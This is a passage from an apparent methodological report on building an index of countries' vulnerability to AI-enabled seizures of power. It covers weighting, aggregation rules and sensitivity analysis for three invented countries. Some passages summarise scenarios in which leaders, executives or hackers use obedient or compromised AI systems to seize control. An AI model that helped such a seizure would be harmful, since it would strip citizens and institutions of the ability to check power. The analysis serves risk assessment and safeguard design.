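But the builder still chooses the groups, and here that choice decides which country comes first, even when all components are weighted equally. With the four current components, AI centralisation has a weight of 0.25 and Corvia comes first. If the builder splits AI centralisation into civilian and military AI, and each country scores the same on both, AI makes up two of five components, or 0.4 of the total, and Belmar comes first. If the builder instead merges the other three components into one called "political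 conditions", AI has a weight of 0.5 and Arden comes first.

Equal weights for components are a reasonable starting point if the builder chooses the components before seeing any scores. Giving every indicator the same weight would be worse. If only 4 of 40 indicators concerned AI, AI would get a total weight of 0.1 because few people have measured it.

### Weights from the data

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the indicators that spreads the countries out most. Indicators that rise and fall together get the largest weights. The OECD handbook says that such weights only correct for overlap between indicators and do not measure their theoretical importance. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) adds that the weights are hard to interpret and explain, and notes that they were dropped from the Product Market Regulation Index in favour of a simpler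 method.

For this index, the weights could even have the wrong sign. In the three invented countries, AI centralisation falls as the other components rise, with correlations of −0.97 or stronger. The first principal component would therefore give AI centralisation a negative weight, and Arden's dependence on one company would make Arden look safer. The handbook's procedure squares the loadings, which are each indicator's correlations with the common pattern, so its weights can't be negative. AI centralisation would then get a positive weight because it moves in the opposite direction from the other components, which is still not a measure of danger.

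The results also depend on technical choices, such as the method of extracting the common factors. The handbook applies the procedure to the eight indicators of the Technology Achievement Index, and the university indicator gets a weight of 0.16 with one extraction method and 0.02 with another.

Latent-variable models have a similar problem. Item response models, like the one Jin uses for coup-proofing, give more influence to items that correlate with the rest. An unobserved components model does much the same for indicators on a continuous scale. It treats each indicator as the hidden quantity plus an error, and gives more weight to indicators with smaller errors, so one with an error variance of 0.25 gets four times the weight of one with a variance of 1. The model has to estimate these variances from how much the indicators differ from one another. If 30 indicators describe courts, armies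 and parties and 3 describe AI, the model will treat the AI indicators as noisy whenever they differ from the other 30, and give them less weight.

Regression on past events would come closer to measuring danger, because it estimates how much each indicator changes the chance of something that has happened. But nearly all recorded coups took place when AI centralisation was close to zero in every country, and a regression can't estimate the effect of something that hardly varied. Regression could estimate weights for the other three components, but only for ordinary coups, and the LSE students' result on courts is a reason not to copy those weights.

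Data envelopment analysis avoids choosing common weights. In the version for composite indices, called "benefit of the doubt", each country gets the weights that make it look best relative to the others. The handbook points out that governments then can't complain about unfair weights, since any others would give them a lower score. It also warns that many countries may reach the maximum. All three invented countries would do so if the builder measured safety as 100 minus each vulnerability score and put no limits on the weights. Arden could put all its weight on its courts, and Corvia on AI centralisation. Belmar could tie with both by weighting AI centralisation and the security forces in a ratio of 3 to 4. This makes the method a poor fit for an index meant to expose weaknesses, because every country could hide its worst one.

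### Weights from experts

In budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the components, and each component's weight is the average number of points it receives. The handbook recommends this method for no more than about ten indicators, because people become inconsistent when they compare too many at once. It also warns that experts may give points to problems that need urgent action rather than to those that matter most.

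Pairwise comparison breaks the task into smaller questions. The expert compares two components at a time and says how many times more important one is, on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose an expert compares three components and leaves elite concentration out to keep the example short:

| | AI centralisation | Security forces | Executive constraints | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI centralisation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.54 |
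| Security forces | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Executive constraints | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.16 |

To get the weights, multiply the numbers in each row, take the cube root and divide by the total for all three rows. For AI centralisation:

∛(1 × 2 × 3) = 1.82

1.82 ÷ (1.82 + 1 + 0.55) = 0.54

The expert's answers are almost consistent. The expert said AI centralisation should count twice as much as the security forces, and the security forces twice as much as executive constraints. This implies that AI centralisation should count four times as much as executive constraints, but the expert said three. The inconsistency ratio, the usual measure of such contradictions, is about 0.01 here. The handbook's rule of thumb is to accept values up to 0.1, although others allow 0.2.

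Suppose the expert changes the last answer and says that executive constraints are twice as important as AI centralisation. The three answers are now circular, and the inconsistency ratio rises to about 0.43. The entries in each row multiply to 1, so every component gets a weight of one third. A reader who saw only the weights might think the expert had judged the three components equally important, so the builder should publish the inconsistency ratio too. Comparing all four components would require six comparisons.

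These methods can produce very different rankings. In the handbook's comparison of 23 countries on the Technology Achievement Index, South Korea comes second with pairwise comparison but fifth with equal weights. Norway is 16th with pairwise comparison and fifth with benefit of the doubt. Finland is first, or tied for first, with every method.

Budget allocation and pairwise comparison usually treat every expert as equally reliable. Cooke's method, named after the risk analyst Roger Cooke, tests them first on questions whose answers the organisers already know. For each question, the expert gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, along with a middle estimate. In 20 questions, about two true values should fall outside the ranges. Experts score well on calibration if their estimates are right about as often as they should be, and well on information if their ranges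 are narrow. Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight, and experts with very poor calibration may get none:

First expert: 0.50 × 1 = 0.50, or 83% of the total

Second expert: 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, or 17% of the total

The second expert was more precise but wrong too often. Test questions for this index could include how many coup attempts succeeded in a given decade, or how fast a developer's computing power grew in a given year. Accurate answers are some evidence of good judgement, but nobody can test whether an expert who gives them is also accurate about an event that has never happened.

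### What 272 experts agreed on

In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 272 experts from 37 countries. They first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and again in November, and 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, but for most questions experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163.

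The experts rated who is vulnerable to a risk and who is responsible for it on a scale from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues counted a result as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

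Part of this gap comes from the scale. At least half the experts must answer 5 to produce a median of 5, which nearly meets the 60% requirement, whereas a median of 3 is possible even if very few experts answer 3. The 90% requirement, however, is harder to meet at a median of 5, because it allows only two different answers there and three around a median of 3. Even so, a builder should expect experts to agree more easily that a component matters a great deal than on whether its weight should be 0.2 or 0.3.

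For severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, with no consensus rule. The risk closest to what this index measures is power centralisation, which also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 without new safeguards (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%). With pragmatic safeguards, the average was 11%. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or authoritarian lock-in.

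An average can hide wide disagreement. If half the experts on a panel say 2% and half say 34%, the average is also 18%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and disagreed more about risks without historical base rates, including power centralisation. Experts are likely to disagree in the same way about the weight of AI centralisation, so the builder should publish the whole spread of their weights.

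The study doesn't supply weights for this index, because nobody asked the experts to compare centralised AI with weak courts. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury et al., 2026) converts the panel's ratings of economic sectors to a scale from 0 to 1, then compares them with how often American federal documents on each risk mention the sector. The paper cautions that the two measures have no common unit, so the results can rank the sectors but can't measure the size of a gap. An index that used ratings of concern about AI as weights would need the same warning.

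### Asking each field about its own half

Experts needed at least two years in a relevant AI role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk to qualify for the Delphi study. An expert on juntas who had never written about AI might not have qualified. Saeri and colleagues also note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that domain experts tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

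The OECD handbook says that experts who set weights should know the whole subject, so a biodiversity index should be weighted by biodiversity experts rather than ornithologists. Very few people know the whole subject of this index. Coup scholars know why garrisons stay in barracks and which officials can stall an order, but they may not know whether a software update could disable a garrison's vehicles. AI researchers may know that, but have little idea what a colonel does when half the army stops responding. If experts from both groups each divide 100 points across the whole index, they have to guess about the other group's field, and the average weights depend on how many of each group the builder invited.

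Asking the groups different questions would be better. AI researchers would estimate the chance that, within five years, AI could do most of the work that a plotter now needs soldiers and officials to do. They would also judge how easily a few people could take control of such systems. Coup scholars would estimate how much each component changes an attempt's chance of success, first assuming that AI can do the soldiers' and officials' work and then assuming that it can't, so they wouldn't have to forecast AI.

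Suppose the coup scholars think that moving AI centralisation from 0 to 100 would add 60 percentage points to the chance of success if AI can do the work, and 5 if it can't. They think each of the other components would add 20 either way. If the AI researchers put the chance at 30%, the average effect of AI centralisation and its weight are:

0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 5 = 21.5

21.5 ÷ (21.5 + 20 + 20 + 20) = 0.26

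If they put it at 70%:

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 5 = 43.5

43.5 ÷ (43.5 + 20 + 20 + 20) = 0.42

Corvia ranks first with the lower forecast and Belmar with the higher one. A reader who disagrees with the ranking can see whether they disagree with the forecast about AI or the judgement about coups. The builder can also update the forecast as AI improves without asking the coup scholars to repeat their work. The builder should then recalculate earlier years' scores with the new weights, so that a change in the weights isn't mistaken for a change in the countries.

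Each group also has its own test questions for Cooke's method, about past coups for the coup scholars and about AI progress for the AI researchers. The hardest estimate is still the 60 points, because the coup scholars have to imagine an army that no country has had. It would help to hold a workshop where AI researchers explain what the systems could do, as long as the scholars then give their estimates separately and anonymously.

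### Why a weight is not the same as influence

Even a carefully chosen weight doesn't show how much a component affects the ranking. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who weights publications, teaching and administrative work equally. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variation in the final scores, while teaching and administration account for less than 2% each.

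Giving all three the same variance doesn't fully solve the problem. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are unrelated to either, the squared correlation with the final score is 0.66 for teaching and for administration, but only 0.23 for publications. (The three figures add up to more than 1 because correlated indicators share some of their influence.) A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, despite the equal weights.

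Paruolo and colleagues measure a component's influence with the correlation ratio, the average share of the variance in final scores that would disappear if that component were fixed. It equals the squared correlation when the relationship is linear, but also works when it is curved. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the four indicators had weights from 11% to 33%, but fixing any one of them would have reduced the variance by roughly 80%. The indicators were so closely correlated that the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two groups of indicators had equal weights, but fixing one would have reduced the variance by about two thirds and fixing the other by less than a tenth. Negative correlations between the groups caused the difference.

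AI centralisation could have the same problem, because many of the countries that adopt AI fastest are rich democracies with strong courts. Suppose an index covers 150 countries and all four components have the same variance and equal weights. The other three have correlations of 0.6 with one another and −0.3 with AI centralisation. The squared correlation with the total is then:

AI centralisation: (1 − 3 × 0.3)² ÷ 5.8 = 0.002

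Each of the others: (1 + 2 × 0.6 − 0.3)² ÷ 5.8 = 0.62

The 5.8 is the sum of all 16 correlations among the four components, including each component's correlation of 1 with itself. AI centralisation has a quarter of the weight but almost no correlation with the final scores, so an index about AI would in practice rank countries by their courts, armies and elites.

*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) shows how to find the reason. The method is to predict the component from the others, then measure how much of the final score's variation the unpredicted part explains. In this example, the unpredicted part of AI centralisation explains 15% of the variation. Its total influence is only 0.2%, so the part correlated with the other components must be about −15%. AI centralisation does affect the scores, but countries with more of it tend to do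 better on the other components, which cancels the effect.

Becker and colleagues also use a computer search to find weights that give each component the influence the index's builder intended. Here, AI centralisation would need a weight of 0.44 to have as much influence as each of the other components. Such weights don't always exist. In four of the five indices where Paruolo and colleagues tried a simpler version of this exercise, no set of positive weights could give the components their stated importance.

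The builder shouldn't choose 0.44 for this reason. That weight would mean that a 10-point rise in AI centralisation cancels a 24-point improvement in executive constraints, even if no expert thought this was a fair trade-off. The figure would also change whenever new countries joined the index. It is better to keep weights whose trade-offs the experts can defend, and to publish each component's influence next to its weight.

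Becker and colleagues regard a negative correlated part as a sign of a conceptual problem. They cite the Sustainable Society Index, where analysts concluded that negatively correlated indicators belonged in a scoreboard rather than a total. If AI centralisation turns out to have almost no influence on the total, the total will be a poor guide to the danger from AI, and readers will need a separate ranking on that component.

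## Whether strong institutions can offset centralised AI

A separate ranking on AI centralisation would show that Arden depends on one company, but not whether Arden's courts make up for it. The index's builder settles that question, knowingly or not, by choosing a formula to combine the four components. The usual formulas differ widely in compensability, the extent to which a good score on one component can make up for a bad score on another.

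Let A stand for AI centralisation, E for weakness of executive constraints, S for exposure of the security forces and C for elite concentration. With equal weights, four possible rules are:

| Rule | Formula | What it claims about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (A + E + S + C) ÷ 4 | Ten points less on E always make up for ten points more on A |
| Geometric mean | ⁴√(A × E × S × C) | One very low score protects a country, even if the others are high |
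| Maximum | The highest of A, E, S and C | A plotter needs only one weak point, and nothing makes up for it |
| Product | A × (E + S + C) ÷ 3 ÷ 100 | Centralised AI is dangerous only to the extent that politics is weak |

They give these results:

| Rule | Arden | Belmar | Corvia | Most vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 40 | 55 | 60 | Corvia |
| Geometric mean | 29.1 | 54.8 | 46.0 | Belmar |
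| Maximum | 90 | 60 | 80 | Arden |
| Product | 21.0 | 28.3 | 7.7 | Belmar |

The numbers can be compared only within a row, because a country that scored 50 on everything would get 50 from the first three rules but 25 from the product.

The arithmetic mean is the most common way to combine indicators, but it relies on the strong assumption that the trade-off between any two indicators does not depend on the values of the others. The OECD handbook explains this requirement and cites laboratory experiments in which sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together harmed plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. If centralised AI and weak courts also amplify each other's effects, the arithmetic mean understates the danger in a country that has both.

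### When a low score is good news

The handbook recommends the geometric mean to index builders who want to limit how far a high score on one indicator can make up for low scores on others. In its example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is only 2.14. If high scores are good, the geometric mean penalises the first country for its three low scores, much as New Zealand lost places in the CORDA pilot because of one weak driver.

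On a scale where high scores mean vulnerability, the effect is reversed. Arden's score of 10 for executive constraints pulls its total down, so the geometric mean understates the danger of its 90 for AI centralisation. The total is also a poor guide for Arden's government, because cutting AI centralisation from 90 to 85 would lower it by 0.4 points, while improving the already excellent courts from 10 to 5 would lower it by 4.6.

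The builder can fix this by subtracting each score from 100 to turn it into a measure of safety, taking the geometric mean and subtracting the result from 100:

Arden: 100 − ⁴√(10 × 90 × 80 × 60) = 54.4

Belmar: 100 − ⁴√(50 × 40 × 50 × 40) = 55.3

Corvia: 100 − ⁴√(90 × 20 × 20 × 30) = 67.8

Arden is now almost level with Belmar, and cutting its AI centralisation by five points would lower its total by 4.9.

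INFORM, an index of the risk of humanitarian crises in 191 countries, uses this method for some of its indicators. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, call it "a smart use of the mathematical properties of geometric aggregation" because it makes high risks stand out. A reversed score of zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so INFORM's developers add a constant to keep the scores above zero. The auditors note that this constant can make it harder to distinguish between the countries most at risk. They suggested a much smaller one, which made little difference to INFORM's results.

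The value used to replace a zero could make a large difference in an index with only four components. If Arden's AI centralisation rose to 100, the reversed score for that component would be zero and Arden's total would be 100, however good its courts were. Replacing the zero with 1 would give a total of 74, and replacing it with 10 would give 54.

### INFORM's multiplication

INFORM combines its three main dimensions differently. JRC's *INFORM Risk Methodology* gives the formula:

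Risk = ∛(hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)

The risk is zero if any of the three scores is zero. Cyclones can't cause a humanitarian crisis in a place that has no cyclones or no people. This holds only if the scores keep their original direction, with zero meaning no risk. A country that scores 8 for hazards and 1 for each of the other two would have a total risk of 2, compared with an arithmetic mean of 3.3.

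The formula closely resembles the product rule. Centralised AI replaces the hazard, and weak politics replaces vulnerability and poor coping capacity. INFORM counts institutional strength under coping capacity, so its formula implies that perfect institutions and infrastructure would eliminate the risk.

The product rule is a reasonable simplification for natural disasters, because a cyclone doesn't change whom the rescue services obey. It fits an AI-enabled seizure of power only if institutions keep their strength as AI spreads, and they might not, because AI might replace soldiers and officials or change whom they obey.

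### Ranking countries without trade-offs

Giuseppe Munda, who supplied the handbook's material on aggregation, describes another method, a non-compensatory ranking that avoids trade-offs between components entirely. It compares every pair of countries on each component and gives that component's weight to the more vulnerable country, or splits the weight equally if they tie. Each possible ranking is then scored by adding up, across all pairs, the weight given to the country it places as more vulnerable. The ranking with the highest total is the final one.

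With equal weights, Corvia beats both Belmar and Arden by 0.75 to 0.25, and Belmar beats Arden by the same margin. The order is Corvia, Belmar, Arden, as with the arithmetic mean. In each pair, AI centralisation alone gives the opposite order, and the three political components outweigh it.

So, unlike the maximum, this method doesn't treat one severe weakness as decisive. It also ignores how much countries differ on each component, so Arden would rank last whether its AI centralisation were 90 or 51. The handbook advises against giving any component more than half the weight, because that component would then decide every comparison alone.

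The method's advantages are that its weights express how important each indicator is and that the builder doesn't need to put the indicators on a common scale. But the number of possible orders grows quickly, reaching 3,628,800 for only ten countries, so a full index would need an algorithm that doesn't check them all. The choice of method can also change real rankings substantially. With equal weights, South Korea comes 5th on the Technology Achievement Index under the arithmetic mean, 9th under the non-compensatory method and 16th under the geometric mean.

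### The Human Development Index

The best-known dispute over compensation concerns the United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) Human Development Index (HDI). The HDI combines life expectancy, schooling and income, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). In 2010 the UNDP replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, as *Improving the Measurement of Human Development* (Herrero, Martínez and Villar, 2010) had proposed.

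Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, quotes the UNDP's reasons for dropping the arithmetic mean from the HDI. It had treated the three dimensions as perfect substitutes, so enough income could make up for any loss of life expectancy. The UNDP also wanted to show how "well rounded" a country's performance was. A member of the HDI team defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, a post from New York University's Development Research Institute, arguing that people benefit more from an improvement in whatever they have least of.

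The critics mostly objected to what the new formula implied about poor countries. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that a policy that cut life expectancy by a year would still have raised Zimbabwe's HDI if it added more than $0.51 a year to income per person. In the richest countries, it would have had to add more than about $9,000.

Zimbabwe's income was so close to the bottom of the scale that improvements in health barely affected its total. Anand cites Ravallion's calculation that, with schooling and income unchanged, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to match the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If a country scores zero on one dimension, improving the others has no effect on its total. Anand also points out that a geometric mean can't be divided into the points each dimension contributes.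 With the arithmetic mean, AI centralisation contributes 22.5 of Arden's 40 points.

In NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), a critic of the new formula agreed that the old one's assumption of perfect substitution was dubious, but objected that changing the formula had, on its own, substantially lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

The switch hardly changed the country rankings, probably because countries with long life expectancies usually also have more schooling and higher incomes. The choice of formula matters more for the three invented countries because the one with the most centralised AI also has the strongest institutions.

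Anand wants the UNDP to return to the arithmetic mean, mainly on the moral ground that an extra year of life should count equally in every country. That argument doesn't apply to vulnerability, because how much a weaker court helps a plotter is a factual question. If weakness of executive constraints rises by 12 points, the arithmetic mean adds 3 points to any country's total. The product adds 3.6 in Arden and 0.4 in Corvia, where there is little AI for a plotter to use. The right figure depends on how institutions and AI affect each other.

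### The case that institutions offset AI

Institutions decide who may deploy AI and on what terms. A legislature can refuse to pay for drones that only the president can command, and a court can stop a government from replacing election officials with software. Davidson and colleagues add that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that other powerful people would have reason to resist a leader who tried to take away their share of control over AI.

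Institutions can also punish early moves. A president who plans to replace the army with obedient machines needs time to buy and deploy them, and the legislature can impeach him before he has enough. Davidson and colleagues think many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they found an easy way to seize power. Safeguards could deter these people, which is a good reason to support them, but deterrence mostly affects how often people try, which this index doesn't measure.

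Requiring leaders to get institutions' permission to deploy AI is a limited safeguard, because institutions may give it. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a popular president replaces officials across the executive branch with AI that puts his directives first. Some officials resign and the press objects, but the courts, under pressure from the president, let the plan go ahead. A war or a pandemic could also give a leader emergency powers to deploy AI with little oversight. A company executive could bypass institutions altogether by building weapons in secret.

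Punishing early moves works only if someone notices them in time and is still strong enough to act. In another scenario, the government tries to break up an AI company that has grown too powerful, and the company's chief executive responds by ordering his robots to build an army of small drones. The government acts against him too late.

South Korea is an example of institutions acting in time. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 members had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

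### The case that they do not

The same night also supports the opposite argument. The Constitutional Court said in its ruling that the assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Assembly members had the law on their side, but they also needed troops who were reluctant to drag them out. Machines that followed Yoon's orders exactly might have kept them from voting.

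Davidson and colleagues make this argument in general terms. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal. A court ruling has no force unless officials carry it out. If obedient AI replaces the people who could refuse orders, the constitution may stay the same but lose much of its effect.

The replacement of soldiers by AI is still a forecast, and orders could still be refused if it happened. Davidson and colleagues expect public pressure for government AI to follow the law, and they suggest requiring several senior officials to approve orders given to military AI, possibly with a judicial veto. A court with that veto could block an order within the system itself, without relying on a soldier to refuse it.

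But such rules are hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the court may disagree about what the law requires, and the AI would have to follow one of them. In South Korea, the soldiers could hesitate, which gave the assembly time. An automated system would need a rule to stop whenever an order's legality was disputed, and military commanders might not accept that.

A plotter also wouldn't need to replace everyone. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so a small automated force near the capital could matter more than a large human army elsewhere. People who keep their posts may not resist either. In one scenario, plotters hack an AI adviser that most of the armed forces use, and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Officers who might have resisted then see no point in trying.

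The two arguments are compatible if they describe different stages. While people still hold the important posts, strong courts and legislatures can limit the AI a leader gets. Once AI has taken over many of these posts, those institutions have fewer people to enforce their decisions.

### How protection could fall

A simple formula illustrates the change:

Protection = institutional strength × share of key posts still held by people

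A key post is one whose holder could stop an unlawful order. With an institutional strength of 0.9, which matches Arden's score for executive constraints, the results are:

| Share of key posts held by people | Protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

Nobody has measured how protection falls as AI takes over key posts, and it may not fall in a straight line. As an illustration, suppose ten people must all cooperate for a plot to succeed, and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 99.9%. It is still 97% with five people left, but 50% with one. In this example, most of the protection remains until only a few people are left.

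If a plotter needs only one loyal unit, automating a tenth of the army might be enough for him to succeed, even if everyone else refused to help. An index should therefore record which posts people still hold, since the share of posts they hold could be misleading on its own.

### Choosing a rule

The arithmetic mean is hard to defend as the main rule. It puts Corvia first for AI-enabled seizures even though AI does only a tenth of the state's critical work, and it assumes that Arden's courts offset centralised AI by the same amount however many officials AI has replaced. The product avoids the first problem. Combining it with the illustration above deals with the second:

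Vulnerability = A × (1 − institutional strength × share of key posts held by people)

Institutional strength now covers all three political components, so it is 1 minus their average divided by 100. That is 0.77 in Arden, 0.43 in Belmar and 0.23 in Corvia. If people hold the same share of key posts in each country, the results are:

| Share of key posts held by people | Arden | Belmar | Corvia |
|---|---|---|---|
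| 1 | 21.0 | 28.3 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.1 | 83.1 | 47.8 | 9.8 |

When people hold every key post, the formula gives the same result as the product. As the share of key posts held by people falls, each country's score approaches its AI centralisation score. Arden scores higher than Belmar once people hold less than about 85% of the posts.

The share of key posts is different from dependence, which is already part of AI centralisation. AI does all of Arden's critical work, but an official may still have to approve what it does. The post counts as held by a person if that official can read the order, understand it and refuse, but not if he or she approves hundreds of orders an hour without reading them.

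Until someone measures this share, the builder should publish a range from the product to the AI centralisation score. That range is 21 to 90 for Arden, 28 to 50 for Belmar and 8 to 10 for Corvia. Arden's range is wide because its safety depends heavily on people who could refuse. The arithmetic mean is still worth publishing for comparison, since readers can easily see what each component adds to it.

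Army officers could still overthrow Corvia's government in an ordinary coup, despite the country's low range. Its scores of 70 to 80 on the other three components are a better guide to that danger.

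## Testing how much the design choices matter

Corvia ranks as the most vulnerable of the three invented countries under an arithmetic mean with equal weights, and the least vulnerable under the product rule. Uncertainty analysis measures how widely a country's score or rank varies when the builder changes choices like these. Sensitivity analysis measures how much of that variation comes from each choice. Readers mainly need the uncertainty analysis, to judge how far to trust a country's rank. The builder also needs the sensitivity analysis, to decide whether to spend the next year collecting better data or settling the weights.

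### Recalculating the index thousands of times

The builder starts by listing the options that a reasonable critic could defend at each step. For an index with 40 indicators and a panel of 20 experts, the list might be:

| Step | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Secret data | Estimate from similar countries, apply the penalty, or assume the worst | 3 |
| Scale for computing power | Low or high ceiling | 2 |
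| Indicators | Keep all 40, or leave out any one | 41 |
| Weights | Those of any one expert | 20 |
| Aggregation | Arithmetic mean, geometric mean or product | 3 |

These options give 3 × 2 × 41 × 20 × 3 = 14,760 versions of the index. A computer picks one option from each row at random, recalculates every country's score and rank, and repeats this a few thousand times. The OECD handbook recommends varying all the choices at once, because two choices can have a larger effect together than either has alone. The builder has to rule out combinations that don't work, such as a geometric mean of z-scores, which fails because some z-scores are negative.

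Each country ends up with a list of ranks, usually summarized as the range left after dropping the lowest and highest 5%. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) also gives the share of runs in which each country takes each rank. It tests the AI index from the news company Tortoise, where raising one weight from 0.11 to 0.12 and lowering another from 0.06 to 0.05 changed the ranking.

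These shares depend on the builder's decisions about which options to include and how often to draw each one, so a country that comes first in 67% of runs doesn't have a 67% chance of being the most vulnerable.

### Six runs by hand

Two rules and three weights on AI centralisation are few enough to calculate by hand. As before, the other three components share the remaining weight equally:

| Rule | Weight of AI centralisation | Arden | Belmar | Corvia | Most vulnerable |
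|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.25 | 40 | 55 | 60 | Corvia |
| Arithmetic | 0.40 | 50 | 54 | 50 | Belmar |
| Arithmetic | 0.50 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 43.3 | Arden |
| Geometric | 0.25 | 29.1 | 54.8 | 46.0 | Belmar |
| Geometric | 0.40 | 36.5 | 53.8 | 33.9 | Belmar |
| Geometric | 0.50 | 42.4 | 53.1 | 27.7 | Belmar |

Belmar comes first in four of the six runs and second in the other two. Arden and Corvia each come first in one run, and their ranks range from first to third.

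Belmar's score hardly changes with the method used to combine its four components, because they are all between 50 and 60. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) compared about a dozen ways of scoring ten countries on sustainable wellbeing and found the same pattern. A country with a high income and almost no environmental achievement came first under one method and last or nearly last under most of the stricter ones. Countries with balanced profiles moved by two places at most.

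### Dividing the variation between the choices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, show how much of the variation comes from each choice. Let Y be the result, such as Arden's score, and let Xᵢ be one of the choices. The first-order index is:

Sᵢ = V(E(Y | Xᵢ)) ÷ V(Y)

E means an average and V a variance. For each option of one design choice, the formula averages the result over all the other choices, then measures how much that average varies between options. Dividing by the total variance gives the share of the variance due to that choice alone.

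For Arden, the average score is 48.89 under the arithmetic mean and 36.02 under the geometric mean. The variance of two equally likely values is the square of half the gap between them:

Rule: ((48.89 − 36.02) ÷ 2)² = 41.41

Arden's average score is 34.56 with a weight of 0.25, 43.25 with 0.40 and 49.55 with 0.50. These differ from the overall average of 42.45 by −7.89, 0.80 and 7.09:

Weight: (7.89² + 0.80² + 7.09²) ÷ 3 = 37.73

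The variance of all six scores is 79.66, so the shares are:

Rule: 41.41 ÷ 79.66 = 52%

Weight: 37.73 ÷ 79.66 = 47%

Interaction: (79.66 − 41.41 − 37.73) ÷ 79.66 = 0.7%

The interaction is the part that neither the weight nor the type of mean explains alone. It is small here because raising the weight from 0.25 to 0.50 adds a similar amount to Arden's score under either mean (16.7 points under the arithmetic mean and 13.3 under the geometric mean).

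The total index includes a choice's interactions with all the others:

Sₜᵢ = E(V(Y | all choices except Xᵢ)) ÷ V(Y)

To find a choice's total index, the builder fixes every other choice and measures the variance that remains. Arden's total index is 0.53 for the rule and 0.48 for the weight. Each of these is the choice's first-order index plus the interaction.

The choice with the highest first-order index is the one to settle first, because settling it would reduce the variation most. If a choice has a total index of zero, any of its options can be used without affecting the results. The handbook's method needs n × (k + 2) recalculations, where k is the number of choices and n is usually in the hundreds or thousands. With five choices and an n of 1,000, that is 7,000 recalculations. The variation can be divided into separate shares only if the choices are independent.

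The answer can be very different for ranks than for scores. If a tie for second place counts as 2.5, the weight explains 78% of the variation in Arden's rank, the rule 1% and the interaction between them 20%. Switching to the geometric mean lowers Arden's score but lowers Corvia's by more, so on average it makes little difference to Arden's rank. The interaction is larger because raising the weight takes Arden from third to first under the arithmetic mean but only to second under the geometric mean. If the builder publishes a ranking, the sensitivity analysis should use ranks.

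### Results for real indices

The handbook tests the Technology Achievement Index in this way. On average, the 23 countries moved almost three places from their original ranks. The handbook then repeated the analysis for 72 countries, using only the arithmetic mean:

| Choice | First-order, three rules | Total, three rules | First-order, arithmetic mean only | Total, arithmetic mean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
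| Scale | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 | 0.135 | 0.214 |
| Aggregation rule | 0.245 | 0.425 | Fixed | Fixed |
| Weighting method | 0.038 | 0.327 | 0.212 | 0.623 |
| Choice of expert | 0.068 | 0.402 | 0.202 | 0.592 |
| Filling gaps | Not tested | Not tested | 0.001 | 0.005 |

In the first analysis, the weighting method explained only 4% of the variation by itself, but 33% when including its interactions with other choices. An index builder who changed one choice at a time could easily have dismissed the weighting method as unimportant.

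The ranking was much more stable once the rule was fixed, and the handbook recommends that builders agree on a rule first. That is reasonable if they have a good argument for the rule, such as evidence on whether courts can restrain a president whose AI obeys every order, but it would be a mistake to choose a rule because it keeps the ranking stable.

The choice of scale made almost no difference to the Technology Achievement Index, but it could matter a great deal for data as lopsided as those on AI computing power. Kelemen and colleagues point out that tests of indices usually vary the weights, the data and the aggregation rule, but not the top and bottom of each scale.

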